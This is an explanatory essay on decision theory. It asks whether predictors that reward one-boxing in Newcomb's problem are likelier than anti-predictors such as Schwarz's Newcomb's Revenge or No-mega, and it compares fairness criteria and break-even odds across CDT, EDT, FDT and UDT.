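# Are predictors that reward one-boxing more probable than predictors that punish it?

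## What is the mirror-image objection to Newcomb's problem?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). There are two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left it empty. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

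| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The mirror-image objection is that one-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem because the predictor rewards people who would one-box, and another predictor could instead reward people who would two-box. It challenges the many one-boxers who think the matter is settled by the fact that one-boxers tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. If people are as likely to meet one kind of predictor as the other, being a one-boxer is no better a bet than being a two-boxer. Whether the objection weakens an agent's argument for one-boxing depends on why that agent one-boxes.

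### Four ways of choosing

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects. Her choice can't change whether the money is already in the opaque box. In each column of the table, the lower row is better by $1,000, so she takes both boxes. The predictor will usually have predicted this and left the opaque box empty, so she usually gets $1,000.

A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that it would be the best news to learn she had done. She one-boxes because learning that she had one-boxed would make her 99% confident that the box is full, which is worth $990,000 on average, while learning that she had two-boxed would be worth only $11,000.

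Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent regards her choice as the output of a mathematical function. She asks which output would be best, given that the function has the same output wherever it is computed. A predictor accurate enough to forecast her choice must have something like that function in its model of her. If the function outputs "one-box" when she computes it, it almost certainly did so in the predictor's model too, and the opaque box is full. So she one-boxes, without needing to believe that her choice changes the past.

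Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent who follows UDT chooses the best policy, which is a complete list of what to do after each possible observation. She rates policies by her prior, the probabilities she held before observing anything, and does not revise it when she faces the boxes. She one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because that policy earns more there, but this argument depends heavily on the assumption that her policy on the problem makes no difference in any other situation.

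### From act to disposition

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were reasoning as EDT prescribes. He found this out through a variant in which both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent takes both boxes in this variant, because she can already see whether the million is there and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. After some discussion, many of his students agreed that their own reasoning supported taking one box even then. They argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the predictor puts the million in.

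That argument is strongest when the agent hears about the game before the prediction is made. Everyone, including two-boxers, agrees that she should then commit to one-boxing if she can, since the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky had argued in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) that an AI that two-boxes and can edit its own code will rewrite itself to one-box if it considers in advance that it might face the problem. He then asked what such an agent should do if it expects a problem of this kind but doesn't know its exact form. It would have to acquire a disposition that does well on such problems in general.

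A disposition is what an agent would do in each situation it might face. Defenders of CDT have long held that a disposition can be good to have even if the act it leads to is not a good one to perform. Yudkowsky quotes the best-known statement of this view, from James Joyce's book on causal decision theory. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she would have been better off as the type who refuses the $1,000, like her friend Irene. Joyce argues that Rachel is wishing for Irene's options, and that it doesn't follow that Irene chose well from them. Yudkowsky disagrees because he thinks nobody should envy another person's mere choice when she could make the same choice herself.

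Schwarz sides with Rachel about the act. He borrows the term "binding" from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne for when an agent turns her future self into an automaton that will carry out a plan. On his view, a bound agent ends up with one box but doesn't *decide* to take just one, because by then she isn't deciding anything.

Perhaps an agent who has heard nothing about a predictor, and may never meet one, should bind herself anyway, just in case. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding and notes that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorsed it. The idea extends naturally from binding oneself case by case to adopting a general rule of acting as agents with successful dispositions act. Schwarz sees FDT as one of the family of theories this produces.

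The case for pre-emptive binding is a simple dominance argument. One-boxers do much better than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem and equally well everywhere else, so it is better to be a one-boxer. Schwarz disputes the claim that they do equally well everywhere else.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's counterexample, which he calls Newcomb's Revenge, again offers the agent a choice between taking an opaque box and taking both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. But here a demon has tried to detect what she would do *in Newcomb's problem*. The opaque box is empty if the demon concluded that she would one-box there, and contains $1 million if it concluded that she would two-box.

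The mirror-image problem poses no dilemma. The demon has not tried to predict the present choice, so leaving the $1,000 behind is neither good news nor a good policy. Followers of all four theories therefore take both boxes, but their boxes don't all contain the same amount. If the demon and the predictor never err, the earnings are as follows.

| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Earns in Newcomb's problem | Earns in Newcomb's Revenge |
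|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

One reader of the post suggested that an FDT agent would bind herself to one-box in the original and two-box in the Revenge. Schwarz replied that of course she would, as would everyone. She still gets only $1,000, because the demon paid out according to her behaviour in the other game, and nothing she does in the Revenge can change that. To get more, she would have to have been a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, and so lose the million that Newcomb's predictor would have paid.

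Schwarz finds the Revenge neither more nor less far-fetched than the original. "Who knows which you are more likely to face?" he asks, and he concludes that without more information about the world we can't say which disposition does better. He also expects friends of FDT to protest that the demon is unfair, and he replies that the demon does to two-boxers exactly the favour that Newcomb's predictor does to one-boxers. (Whether any principled test of fairness separates the two is a dispute of its own.)

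The Revenge undercuts the claim that one-boxers are better off in general, and with it any theory that tells an agent to one-box because having that disposition is beneficial. But an EDT agent who knows they are facing Newcomb's boxes still has a reason to one-box, because doing so is evidence that the opaque box in front of them is full. This is true even if demons outnumber predictors a thousand to one.

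### Omega and No-mega

The same idea had surfaced thirteen years earlier on LessWrong, a discussion forum much concerned with decision theory, in response to a puzzle by one of its contributors, Vladimir Nesov. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if she is someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed tails. Paying now gains her nothing. Before the toss, though, being the paying type was worth

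0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and being the refusing type was worth nothing.

Followers of CDT and EDT refuse when Omega asks for the $100, even though they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand, as LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out. A UDT agent pays. The mugging is the first worked example in Dai's post, with heads and tails swapped. The agent looks for the output that makes the whole two-branch program go best, which is to give the $100.

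In the comments on Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging*, one commenter introduced No-mega, who is as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega appears, describes the mugging, and predicts what the agent would have done if Omega had asked for the $100 and she had never met No-mega. He gives $10,000 to those who would have refused and nothing to those who would have paid. He asks no question and offers no choice. The commenter then imagined a magic box labeled with a number *p*, which releases No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, and asked what one should precommit to before opening it. The answer depends on *p*. When asked whether this had a point, the commenter replied that a superintelligence rewarding one predicted act can exist "just as easily" as one rewarding the other. The commenter expected to meet neither and declined to precommit for the time being.

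Another reader replied that once Omega has appeared, the probability that Omega exists is about 1, while No-mega remains a fantasy, so the agent has no reason to worry about him. This is a good answer for an agent who updates on what she sees. As a further commenter pointed out, a UDT agent cannot use it, because she rates her policy by the prior she held before anyone appeared. In Dai's formulation, an agent who receives an observation may ignore a possible world only if that world never presents her with the observation and nothing in it depends on how she would respond to it. No-mega's world fails the second condition, because what happens there depends on how she would respond to Omega. It therefore keeps its full prior weight in her calculation, even after Omega appears.

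UDT goes furthest in choosing by policy and is also the theory most exposed to the objection. Its advice to pay Omega, or to one-box, depends on a prior that gives enough weight to predictors that reward those choices. The thought experiments stipulate such a prior, but a realistic prior may not give those predictors enough weight.

### Three kinds of mirror image

Writers on both sides use "the reverse of Newcomb's problem" for at least three different set-ups as if they were the same. A reply that answers one may not answer another.

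In a plain reversal, the predictor fills the opaque box if she expects the agent to take both boxes in this same game. Anyone who knows the rules will take both, whatever decision theory she follows, because two-boxing has better effects, is better news and is a better policy. If the predictor is right, they all collect $1,001,000, so no theory puts its followers at a disadvantage. Someone who one-boxes out of habit would lose, but no theory recommends that.

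In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, looked for a more damaging reversal. He wanted to show one-boxers that a predictor can make *any* kind of rational agent poor. He imagined a predictor who announces that she will leave a million exactly when she expects the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard, whichever choice that is. He then proved that no such game is possible. EDT favors one-boxing exactly when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the difference is more than 0.001, two-boxing is irrational and the predictor rewards it, so the million is likely given two-boxing and unlikely given one-boxing, which contradicts the assumption. If the difference is less than 0.001, one-boxing is irrational and the predictor rewards it, so the difference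 is close to 1, which is again a contradiction. If the difference is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million, so both probabilities are near zero and can't differ by 0.001.

When a reward for an act is announced, EDT recommends that act, so an EDT agent can lose to a predictor of this sort only "by surprise", as Lewis put it. He regretted this because it left the two camps at a standoff, in which one-boxers could consistently go on treating their riches as evidence of good sense.

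Schwarz, who counts himself a two-boxer, tried to get around this in *Poor one-boxers* (2012). His agent cares only about the money she can spend today. Each morning she receives a pension, then faces a small Newcomb problem with $10 in the transparent box and either $100 or nothing in the opaque one, depending on a psychologist's prediction, which is about 99% accurate. The pension is $1,000 if she took both boxes the day before and $100 if she took one. She already has today's pension when she chooses, so her choice neither affects it nor gives her evidence about it. On most days, the EDT agent ends up with $200 by one-boxing and the CDT agent with $1,010 by two-boxing, so here two-boxers can ask why one-boxers aren't rich.

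Schwarz is right to claim only that the story "comes close" to the reversal Lewis thought impossible, because the psychologist is an ordinary Newcomb predictor who favours one-boxers, and yesterday's choice causes the extra money. The case is also not an objection to choosing by policy. Always one-boxing yields about $200 a day and always two-boxing about $1,010, so a UDT agent would two-box here and be as rich as the CDT agent. The story does establish that agents who follow EDT can be the poorer ones, foreseeably and day after day.

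**A cross-problem anti-predictor** rewards an agent for what she would do in a different problem from the one she now faces. Newcomb's Revenge and No-mega are both examples. Lewis's proof does not apply to them, because the reward does not depend on any act now available to her and so cannot make that act rational. Knowing the rules helps only if she knew them early enough, and believed them firmly enough, to change what she would do in the other problem. The mirror-image objection gets its force from this kind of anti-predictor.

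**A theory-targeting environment** pays according to the decision theory the agent uses, whatever she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the silly rule of picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers prosper if a reliable predictor rewards exactly them and punishes everyone else. We can distinguish such a case from the cross-problem kind by holding the agent's choices fixed, varying only the reasoning behind them, and seeing whether the payoff changes. Yudkowsky's earlier post already contains this test in substance. Newcomb's predictor pays everyone she expects to one-box, whatever their reasons, while a being who rewards only followers of the alphabetical rule gives nothing to someone who picks the same option on other grounds.

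In 2019 a LessWrong user called geropy proposed an "Inverse Newcomb's Problem" in *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*. Its predictor fills the opaque box if she expects the agent to two-box "in the standard Newcomb's problem", so the test classes her as a cross-problem anti-predictor, though the name suggests a plain reversal. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's Revenge, three years before Schwarz's post. The FDT agent gets $1,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000, and both take both boxes. One commenter felt that this looked more like a predictor punishing a particular decision theory, but the payoffs depend on what the agent would do in the standard problem. A CDT agent who had bound herself to one-box there would also get $1,000, and anyone who would two-box there, for any reason, would get the million.

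Geropy, writing before Schwarz, went further and added up the winnings of agents who face each problem once. The FDT agent makes $1,001,000 in total and the CDT agent makes $1,002,000. The FDT agent makes $1,000 less because it leaves the transparent box behind in the standard problem. Geropy states that the predictor is 99% accurate but calculates the totals as if she never erred. If she is equally accurate in both problems, her errors cancel and the expected totals are the same as these.

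This sum supports CDT only if the two problems are equally likely, and geropy asserts that they are, arguing that everything depends on a hypothetical predictor's motives and that nothing could justify favouring one motive over the other. Schwarz makes the weaker claim that we don't know which problem is more likely, which shows only that the argument for becoming a one-boxer is incomplete. Inferring equal odds from this ignorance requires a further principle, that possibilities we can't tell apart deserve equal probability, and one good reason to expect one sort of predictor more than the other would block the inference.

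## Can punishing environments be ruled out as unfair tests?

One-boxers would not need to know which predictor is more common if they could show that cases in which the predictor punishes one-boxing are unfair tests of a decision theory. A rule that excludes unfair tests would also help them answer two-boxers, who have long complained that Newcomb's problem is itself rigged. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) has an imaginary causal decision theorist make this complaint. The theorist says that the predictor has decided to punish rational agents, and that he can "just as easily" imagine one who punishes the followers of any rival theory.

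Yudkowsky agrees that we can imagine punishing environments, and describes a predictor that leaves the opaque box empty for followers of a rival theory, Q, and puts the million in it for everyone else. This is a theory-targeting environment, and he doesn't think losing money in it counts against Q. He wants a definition of a fair test that excludes this environment but includes Newcomb's problem.

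### Problems that depend only on the agent's decision

He starts from the test in his 2008 post, that agents who make the same choice should get the same payoff. A record of past payoffs can't establish that an environment passes this test, as he shows with an example about vaccines. Nearly everyone takes vaccine A and is ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people of one genotype ill for a month and people of the other genotype ill for a day. The few people who have taken B all happen to be of the first type, so the record makes it look as if only the choice of vaccine matters. Someone of the second type who knows all this would be foolish to take A.

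Yudkowsky therefore applies his criterion to the mechanism that produces the payoffs. A problem is **decision-determined** if a full description of its mechanism mentions only one property of the agent, namely what sort of choice she makes in some decision, and if she faces that decision at some point in the problem. Chance may play a part, so the predictor can be fallible. Newcomb's problem qualifies. We mention the agent's choice once to say what the predictor puts in the box and once to say which boxes the agent takes, and we need no other fact about her. (Nozick's original version does not quite qualify. In a footnote, he has the predictor leave the box empty if she expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin, so the payoff depends partly on how the agent decides. Yudkowsky drops this detail.)

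On a decision-determined problem that she fully understands, an agent can work out which kind of chooser does best and choose as that kind does, so no other agent can systematically do better. This seems a good reason to make such problems the standard, but the same reason applies to **action-determined** problems, in which the payoffs depend on the agent only through acts she has already performed. No agent can do better on these than one who follows CDT. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor responds to a choice the agent hasn't yet made. A two-boxer who calls it unfair can therefore define "unfair" as precisely as Yudkowsky does.

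Yudkowsky prefers the wider class because other people do treat us according to what they expect us to do. His example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert and promises to reward a passing driver for rescuing him. In Yudkowsky's version, the reward is $100, and the rescue would cost the driver $20 in food and gas. Once the hitchhiker is home, he will have no selfish reason to pay. A selfish driver who is a good judge of character will rescue him only if he would pay anyway. If she drives off, she does it to avoid losing $20, not to punish him for being rational.

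### Which criteria exclude Newcomb's Revenge?

Newcomb's Revenge is not decision-determined. The demon pays the agent according to what she would do in Newcomb's problem, which she isn't facing and may never face. Yudkowsky's definition excludes the case only because it requires the agent to face the decision her payoff depends on.

Yudkowsky can't easily keep that requirement without excluding cases he wants to include. He writes that the agent must "definitely face" the decision, but a hitchhiker whom the driver leaves in the desert never gets to decide whether to pay. The driver has judged him by a choice he will never make, much as the demon judges the agent in the Revenge. Yudkowsky does admit that real hitchhikers don't face a strictly decision-determined problem, but his reason is that some people blush more readily than others or wrongly believe themselves trustworthy. He seems to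 count the case as decision-determined if the driver is an ideal predictor, even though it doesn't meet his definition as strictly worded.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a recent defence of a modified FDT, uses the term "counterfactual predictor" for a predictor that responds to what the agent would have done in a situation that may never arise. The demon in the Revenge fits this description, but so do the driver and Omega in the counterfactual mugging. A ban on all counterfactual predictors would therefore also remove the examples that defenders of FDT use most often.

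A contributor to LessWrong proposed a criterion that separates the driver from the demon. The agent must know which thought experiment she is in, and the predictor may consider only what she would do in situations within that experiment, while she still knows she is in it. This allows the driver, because the hitchhiker knows his own story, and arriving home and deciding whether to pay is part of it. It excludes the demon, which considers what the agent would do if she believed she were in Newcomb's problem, when she is actually in the Revenge. The contributor had earlier invented a punisher of one-boxers that works in much the same way, and gave it as an example of what the criterion disallows.

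This criterion requires that the agent know what her choice will be used for. We can see this by joining the two problems together. Suppose an agent knows that she will face Newcomb's problem and then the Revenge, and that the demon will pay according to what she does in the first stage with this knowledge. The combined problem is decision-determined, and it also meets the LessWrong criterion. If the predictor and the demon never err, the totals are

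one box in the first stage: $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,001,000

two boxes in the first stage: $1,000 + $1,001,000 = $1,002,000.

An FDT agent who understands this takes both boxes in the first stage, and no one gets more than she does. Geropy calculated the same totals, but geropy's FDT agent got the lower one because she one-boxed without considering the second problem. So FDT agents lose to anti-predictors that they didn't know about in time or thought too unlikely to matter.

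### Problems that don't refer to the agent's theory

The philosopher Preston Greene sets a looser condition in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). He thinks we should test decision theories much as we test medicines, by imagining agents who differ only in the theory they use and working out which do best on average. He counts only **theory-extensional** tests, in which the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. He calls tests that do make such a reference **theory-intensional**.

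Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever theory leads to it. Greene rejects the popular complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality, since a predictor who did that would be looking for irrational people, which would be a very different problem. A problem in which a demon kills everyone who uses CDT is theory-intensional. Greene compares counting these deaths against CDT to concluding that a flu treatment doesn't work because patients on a placebo did better, when someone had poisoned every patient who received the treatment and no one else.

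Newcomb's Revenge seems to pass Greene's test. The demon rewards a predicted choice, and it treats a CDT agent who has bound herself to one-box the same way it treats an FDT agent. The case also fits Greene's design for these experiments, which start when an agent can adopt a theory and count all the consequences of adopting it. Those consequences include an empty box if she adopts FDT before the demon inspects her.

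A defender of FDT might reply that the demon is making a disguised reference to the agent's theory. A demon could indeed target followers of CDT without mentioning CDT. It could draw up a long list of hypothetical problems, work out how a follower of CDT would answer each one, and kill anyone who would give all the same answers. Greene's word "essential" presumably rules this out, since the list's only purpose is to identify followers of CDT. But the demon in the Revenge uses only one answer, which followers of both EDT and FDT would give, as would people who have no theory and just want the million. It is hard to see this as a disguised reference to any particular theory.

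The results for all four criteria are as follows.

| Criterion | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Demon that kills users of CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-determined | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Decision-determined (Yudkowsky) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Theory-extensional (Greene) | Passes | Seems to pass | Fails |
| Predicts only choices inside the known problem (LessWrong) | Passes | Fails | Fails |

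All four criteria exclude the demon that kills users of CDT. They differ on the other two problems, and the choice of criterion largely determines which decision theory wins. The LessWrong contributor acknowledged that Newcomb's problem is obviously fair by the proposed definition, and that the main argument would be over why anyone should use that definition when other definitions would favour CDT or EDT.

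### Are the two problems "completely analogous"?

Schwarz thinks Newcomb's problem and the Revenge are "completely analogous" as far as fairness goes, since they differ only in which disposition the demon favours.

This description omits a difference between the two problems. In Newcomb's problem, getting the million is correlated with what the agent does after hearing the rules. In the Revenge, everyone does the same thing after hearing the rules, but they leave with very different sums. Yudkowsky objects to predictors that target a theory because we expect agents to earn their money by working out the consequences of their decisions, not to be "paid just for showing up", and this objection applies equally to the Revenge.

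But a two-boxer can also call Newcomb's problem unfair. In *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, jaek (2019) says it punishes rational agents. In the comments, Joar Skalse reports that Joyce also considers it unfair, because one-boxers like Irene get better options than two-boxers like Rachel. On this view, Irene and Rachel face different problems, and Irene gets the million for being the type of agent who one-boxes rather than for the act of one-boxing.

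So there is a real difference between the two problems, and Schwarz is wrong if he means there is none. But this difference makes one problem fairer than the other only if we hold agents responsible for predictions of their choices as well as for the effects. One-boxers who follow FDT hold agents responsible for both, while two-boxers hold them responsible only for the effects. A fairness criterion that relies on the difference can explain why the Revenge doesn't move FDT's defenders, but it gives a two-boxer no new reason to agree with them.

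A defender of FDT who commented on Schwarz's post in 2023 argued instead that people constantly use character to decide whether to trust each other, while "revengeful demons" are thankfully rare. That is a claim about how often we meet each kind of predictor, and it may well be true. If it is, defenders of one-boxing don't need a rule that excludes the Revenge.

### Critics who don't need an unfair demon

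Some of the best-known criticism of FDT would still apply under any of these rules. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill agrees with the spirit of judging theories by how much utility their followers achieve. He finds the measure underspecified, but thinks FDT does very poorly by it however we make it precise. He proposes a constraint, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would give her should take the act that gives her the most.

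His counterexample is called Bomb. An agent must go Left or Right, and going Right is safe but costs $100. A predictor who almost never errs has put a deadly bomb in Left if she expected the agent to go Right, and nothing there if she expected Left. The agent finds a note from the predictor saying that she expected Right and that the bomb is in Left. FDT still recommends Left, because agents who would go Left even after reading such a note almost never find a bomb. FDT's defenders can't dismiss this predictor as they dismiss the demon in the Revenge, because she responds to the choice she predicts in the same problem the agent faces, not to the agent's decision theory.

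FDT's supporters have to defend the advice itself. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* does so by comparing the agent to a company that refuses to pay ransoms. If extortionists can predict the refusal, they will leave the company alone except once in a trillion trillion times, when they predict wrongly and attack. The policy is still worth having. This is a good argument for the policy, but critics reply that once the agent is holding the note, she is no longer choosing a policy.

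The blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes an openly unfair demon that pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. The demon appears in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of an exchange that predates his long 2026 case against FDT, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He concludes that being rational doesn't always make you richer, so two-boxers' poverty in Newcomb's problem is no more evidence against two-boxing than missing out on the billion is against FDT. Schwarz takes much the same view in his referee report on the FDT paper.

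The question of fairness hardly arises for these critics, because they don't measure rationality by earnings. People who do can use Greene's distinction to give a reasonable answer to the billion-dollar demon, which is that being paid for using a theory isn't evidence of how well the theory chooses. But the distinction doesn't answer the Revenge, which is still a problem for them.

### What an agent should do about unfair cases

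If we agreed on a fairness criterion that excluded the Revenge, an FDT agent's losses there would not count against FDT as an account of good decision-making. But someone choosing a disposition for herself or for a machine wants to know how she or it will fare, and the losses are just as large if the test is unfair.

Greene's flu trial illustrates the difference. If someone has poisoned the treatment group, the trial can't show whether the drug works. But a patient in a town where a poisoner targets people who take the drug has an excellent reason not to take it, however well it works. Whether she should worry depends on how many poisoners there are and how likely she is to catch the flu.

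A commenter called Vaniver made a similar point in reply to jaek, who doubted that a problem could be fair if others have the agent's source code or copies of the agent. Vaniver expected agents to be reasoning about each other's code fairly soon, and asked what the point of calling such problems unfair would be. Vaniver's answer was that no agent can do well everywhere, so it makes sense to do badly in worlds that don't exist in exchange for doing better in worlds that do. This is a sensible reason to ignore some problems, but it permits an agent to ignore the Revenge only if she has grounds for thinking that such demons are absent or very rare.

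Real predictors are also hard to sort into fair and unfair. *Pragmatic FDT* describes a predictor who knows that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and who puts the million in the box only for Scots. Her record would look much like that of Newcomb's predictor, since most of the millions would go to one-boxers. But a Scot who took both boxes would still get the million, and an English one-boxer would get nothing. An agent who sees only the record has to guess how she decides when to fill the box, just as the people choosing between vaccines have to guess at the mechanism.

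Greene suspects that no theory does best on every problem that meets his conditions for fairness. He says that one theory is a better guide than another to the extent that it does better on the problems we are studying. If the Revenge meets his conditions, we still have to decide how much weight to give it.

Yudkowsky asked what use there is in "objecting that real life is unfair". He was addressing two-boxers who refuse to consider predictors, but the question applies equally to one-boxers who refuse to consider anti-predictors. He also argued that there is no minimum amount of predictability below which CDT becomes acceptable. If how other people treat us depends on our dispositions by even 0.0001, CDT gets the expected utilities slightly wrong. He added that there would be a minimum if taking account of this influence had a drawback, such as doing worse on other problems, but he saw no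 obvious one. One-boxers do worse on the Revenge, so an agent who might meet its demon has to weigh that loss against what she expects to gain from predictors like Newcomb's.

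## How much likelier must rewarding predictors be?

Suppose an agent may meet either Newcomb's predictor or the demon from Newcomb's Revenge, and neither ever errs. With the predictor, being a one-boxer gains her $999,000, because she gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. With the demon it costs her $1,000,000, because she gets $1,000 instead of $1,001,000. If P is her probability of meeting the predictor and D her probability of meeting the demon, one-boxing is the better disposition when

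P × $999,000 > D × $1,000,000.

So P must be more than about 1.001 times D. An agent who is sure to meet exactly one of the two reaches these break-even odds when she is 50.03% confident that it will be the predictor.

If predictors and demons are equally likely, two-boxers are ahead by only $1,000, the difference between geropy's two totals. Almost any reason to expect more predictors than demons would therefore favour one-boxing, but an equally slight reason to expect more demons would favour two-boxing.

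The chance of meeting neither being doesn't affect which disposition is better, because both earn the same in a life without predictors. It does matter if the disposition costs something to acquire. If she has two chances in a million of meeting the predictor and one in a million of meeting the demon, the 2 to 1 odds favor becoming a one-boxer, but doing so is worth only about a dollar.

### Errors and unequal prizes

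Now let the predictor and the demon each be right with probability q, and write M for $1,000,000. In Newcomb's problem a one-boxer expects qM and a two-boxer expects (1 − q)M + $1,000, so one-boxing gains (2q − 1)M − $1,000. In the Revenge everyone takes the extra $1,000, and one-boxers find the million only when the demon errs, so their disposition loses them (2q − 1)M. The break-even odds are

(2q − 1)M / ((2q − 1)M − $1,000).

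At q = 0.9, the required odds are 800,000/799,000, or about 1.00125. Even at q = 0.501, barely better than guessing, they are 2. They rise steeply as q falls further, and at q = 0.5005 no odds are good enough, because one-boxers no longer do better even in Newcomb's problem. This is the 0.001 threshold from Lewis's proof.

Newcomb's predictor may be more accurate than the demon, because she can watch what people do and learn from her mistakes. The demon can't learn this way from the Revenge, because everyone takes both boxes there, whatever they would have done in the other game. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and the demon 70%, the odds needed fall to 400,000/799,000, so one-boxing pays even if demons are nearly twice as common as predictors.

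The size of the prizes makes a bigger difference. The required odds are so close to even mainly because Schwarz gave his demon the same prize as Newcomb's predictor. If the demon offered $10 million, the predictor would have to be about ten times as likely as the demon. If it offered $100,000, the predictor would only have to be about a tenth as likely. So even if rewarding predictors are twice as common as anti-predictors, we can't tell which disposition pays more without knowing how much each kind gives out.

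The counterfactual mugging needs better odds than Newcomb's problem does. Being someone who would pay Omega is worth $4,950 before the toss, and it costs $10,000 if No-mega turns up instead, so Omega must be 10,000/4,950, or about 2.02, times as likely as No-mega. This also answers the question about the magic box that releases one or the other. The agent should resolve to pay if the box releases No-mega with probability below 4,950/14,950, or about 33%. (A reader who worked this out in the thread got 31%, having made Omega's prize ten times the payment instead of a hundred times.)

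The requirement is about twice as high here because No-mega always pays the people he favours, while Omega pays hers only on heads. If No-mega also tossed a coin first, the required odds would fall back to about 1.01.

| Pair of predictors | Gain from the rewarded disposition | Loss from it | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Revenge, no errors | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | 1.001 |
| The same, each right 90% of the time | $799,000 | $800,000 | 1.00125 |
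| The same, each right 50.1% of the time | $1,000 | $2,000 | 2 |
| No errors, Revenge prize of $10 million | $999,000 | $10,000,000 | 10.01 |
| Omega and No-mega | $4,950 | $10,000 | 2.02 |
| Omega and a No-mega who pays only on heads | $4,950 | $5,000 | 1.01 |

### When should the agent take the odds?

In 2020 the LessWrong user winwonce argued from odds like these that UDT may not tell an agent to pay Omega. winwonce gave Omega and No-mega a probability of one half each. A disposition to pay is then worth half of $4,950, or $2,475, while a disposition to refuse is worth half of $10,000, or $5,000. winwonce admitted feeling that Omega was somehow more real than No-mega, but could not make this precise. *All of winwonce's Comments + Replies* contains much of the debate that followed.

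An agent who updates can easily reply that she has met Omega and not No-mega. But she has also seen the coin land tails, and if she updates on that too, paying just loses her $100. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a question on another forum, presents this as a dilemma. If the agent updates on meeting Omega, why not on the coin? If she updates on neither, only the prior she had before she learned anything about the world matters.

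One reply accepted the second half of the dilemma, arguing that an agent with a broad prior would pay because muggers are likelier to exist than anti-muggers. The questioner was surprised that so many people say UDT pays without mentioning this assumption. Another reply defended the omission on the grounds that a thought experiment tests one feature of a theory, so if a realistic prior favoured anti-muggers, we would have to change the thought experiment. That is a fair defence if we want to know how UDT differs from CDT, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to become a person who pays.

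In winwonce's thread, the user interstice looked for a way to keep the easy reply without giving up UDT. Suppose the prior gives a 75% chance that a sign will read "press the red button for $5" and a 25% chance that it will read "press the green button for $5". A UDT agent who sees the green sign presses green, even though she still gives the red-sign worlds three times the weight of the green-sign worlds. Her response to a green sign makes no difference in the red-sign worlds, so she can ignore them under Dai's rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. interstice suggested that seeing Omega has the same effect, because the agent then has far more influence over Omega's actions than over No-mega's.

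winwonce correctly objected that No-mega's world, unlike the red-sign worlds, does depend on the response in question. interstice then turned to a different argument, that a shorter description makes Omega the likelier of the two.

Another commenter thought winwonce was essentially right. UDT is "hugely sensitive to the prior", this commenter wrote, and could recommend almost anything if the prior were odd enough. The less probable a problem is to begin with, the more easily other possibilities in the prior can outweigh it. Thought experiments about Omega are vulnerable to this, since hardly anyone gives her much prior probability. A further reply was that CDT and EDT are sensitive to their priors too, but we have more practice at leaving out irrelevant possibilities when we use them. Nobody analysing an ordinary experiment allows for a refrigerator falling on the apparatus. The comparison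 is reasonable up to a point, but an agent who updates can rule out the refrigerator by looking up, while a UDT agent can't rule out No-mega by looking around and not seeing him.

Vladimir Nesov, who invented the counterfactual mugging, objected that winwonce's argument "proves too much". If we can add a No-mega to any story, we can also add a being that pays $50,000 to people who would pay Omega, or one that rewards cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, or one that rewards defection. We could then get any answer we liked to any of the standard problems. winwonce replied that we can ignore such beings in most problems, but that a person who commits herself to paying Omega is already betting on one god over another, as in Pascal's wager. She has to bet without knowing which she will meet, because by the time she meets Omega the coin has landed.

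Nesov answered that not committing is just one option among others in an expected-utility calculation, and a No-mega can make its value just as arbitrary. He added that we may not need to ban No-megas, because if nobody has told us what they reward, their incentives point in every direction and almost certainly cancel.

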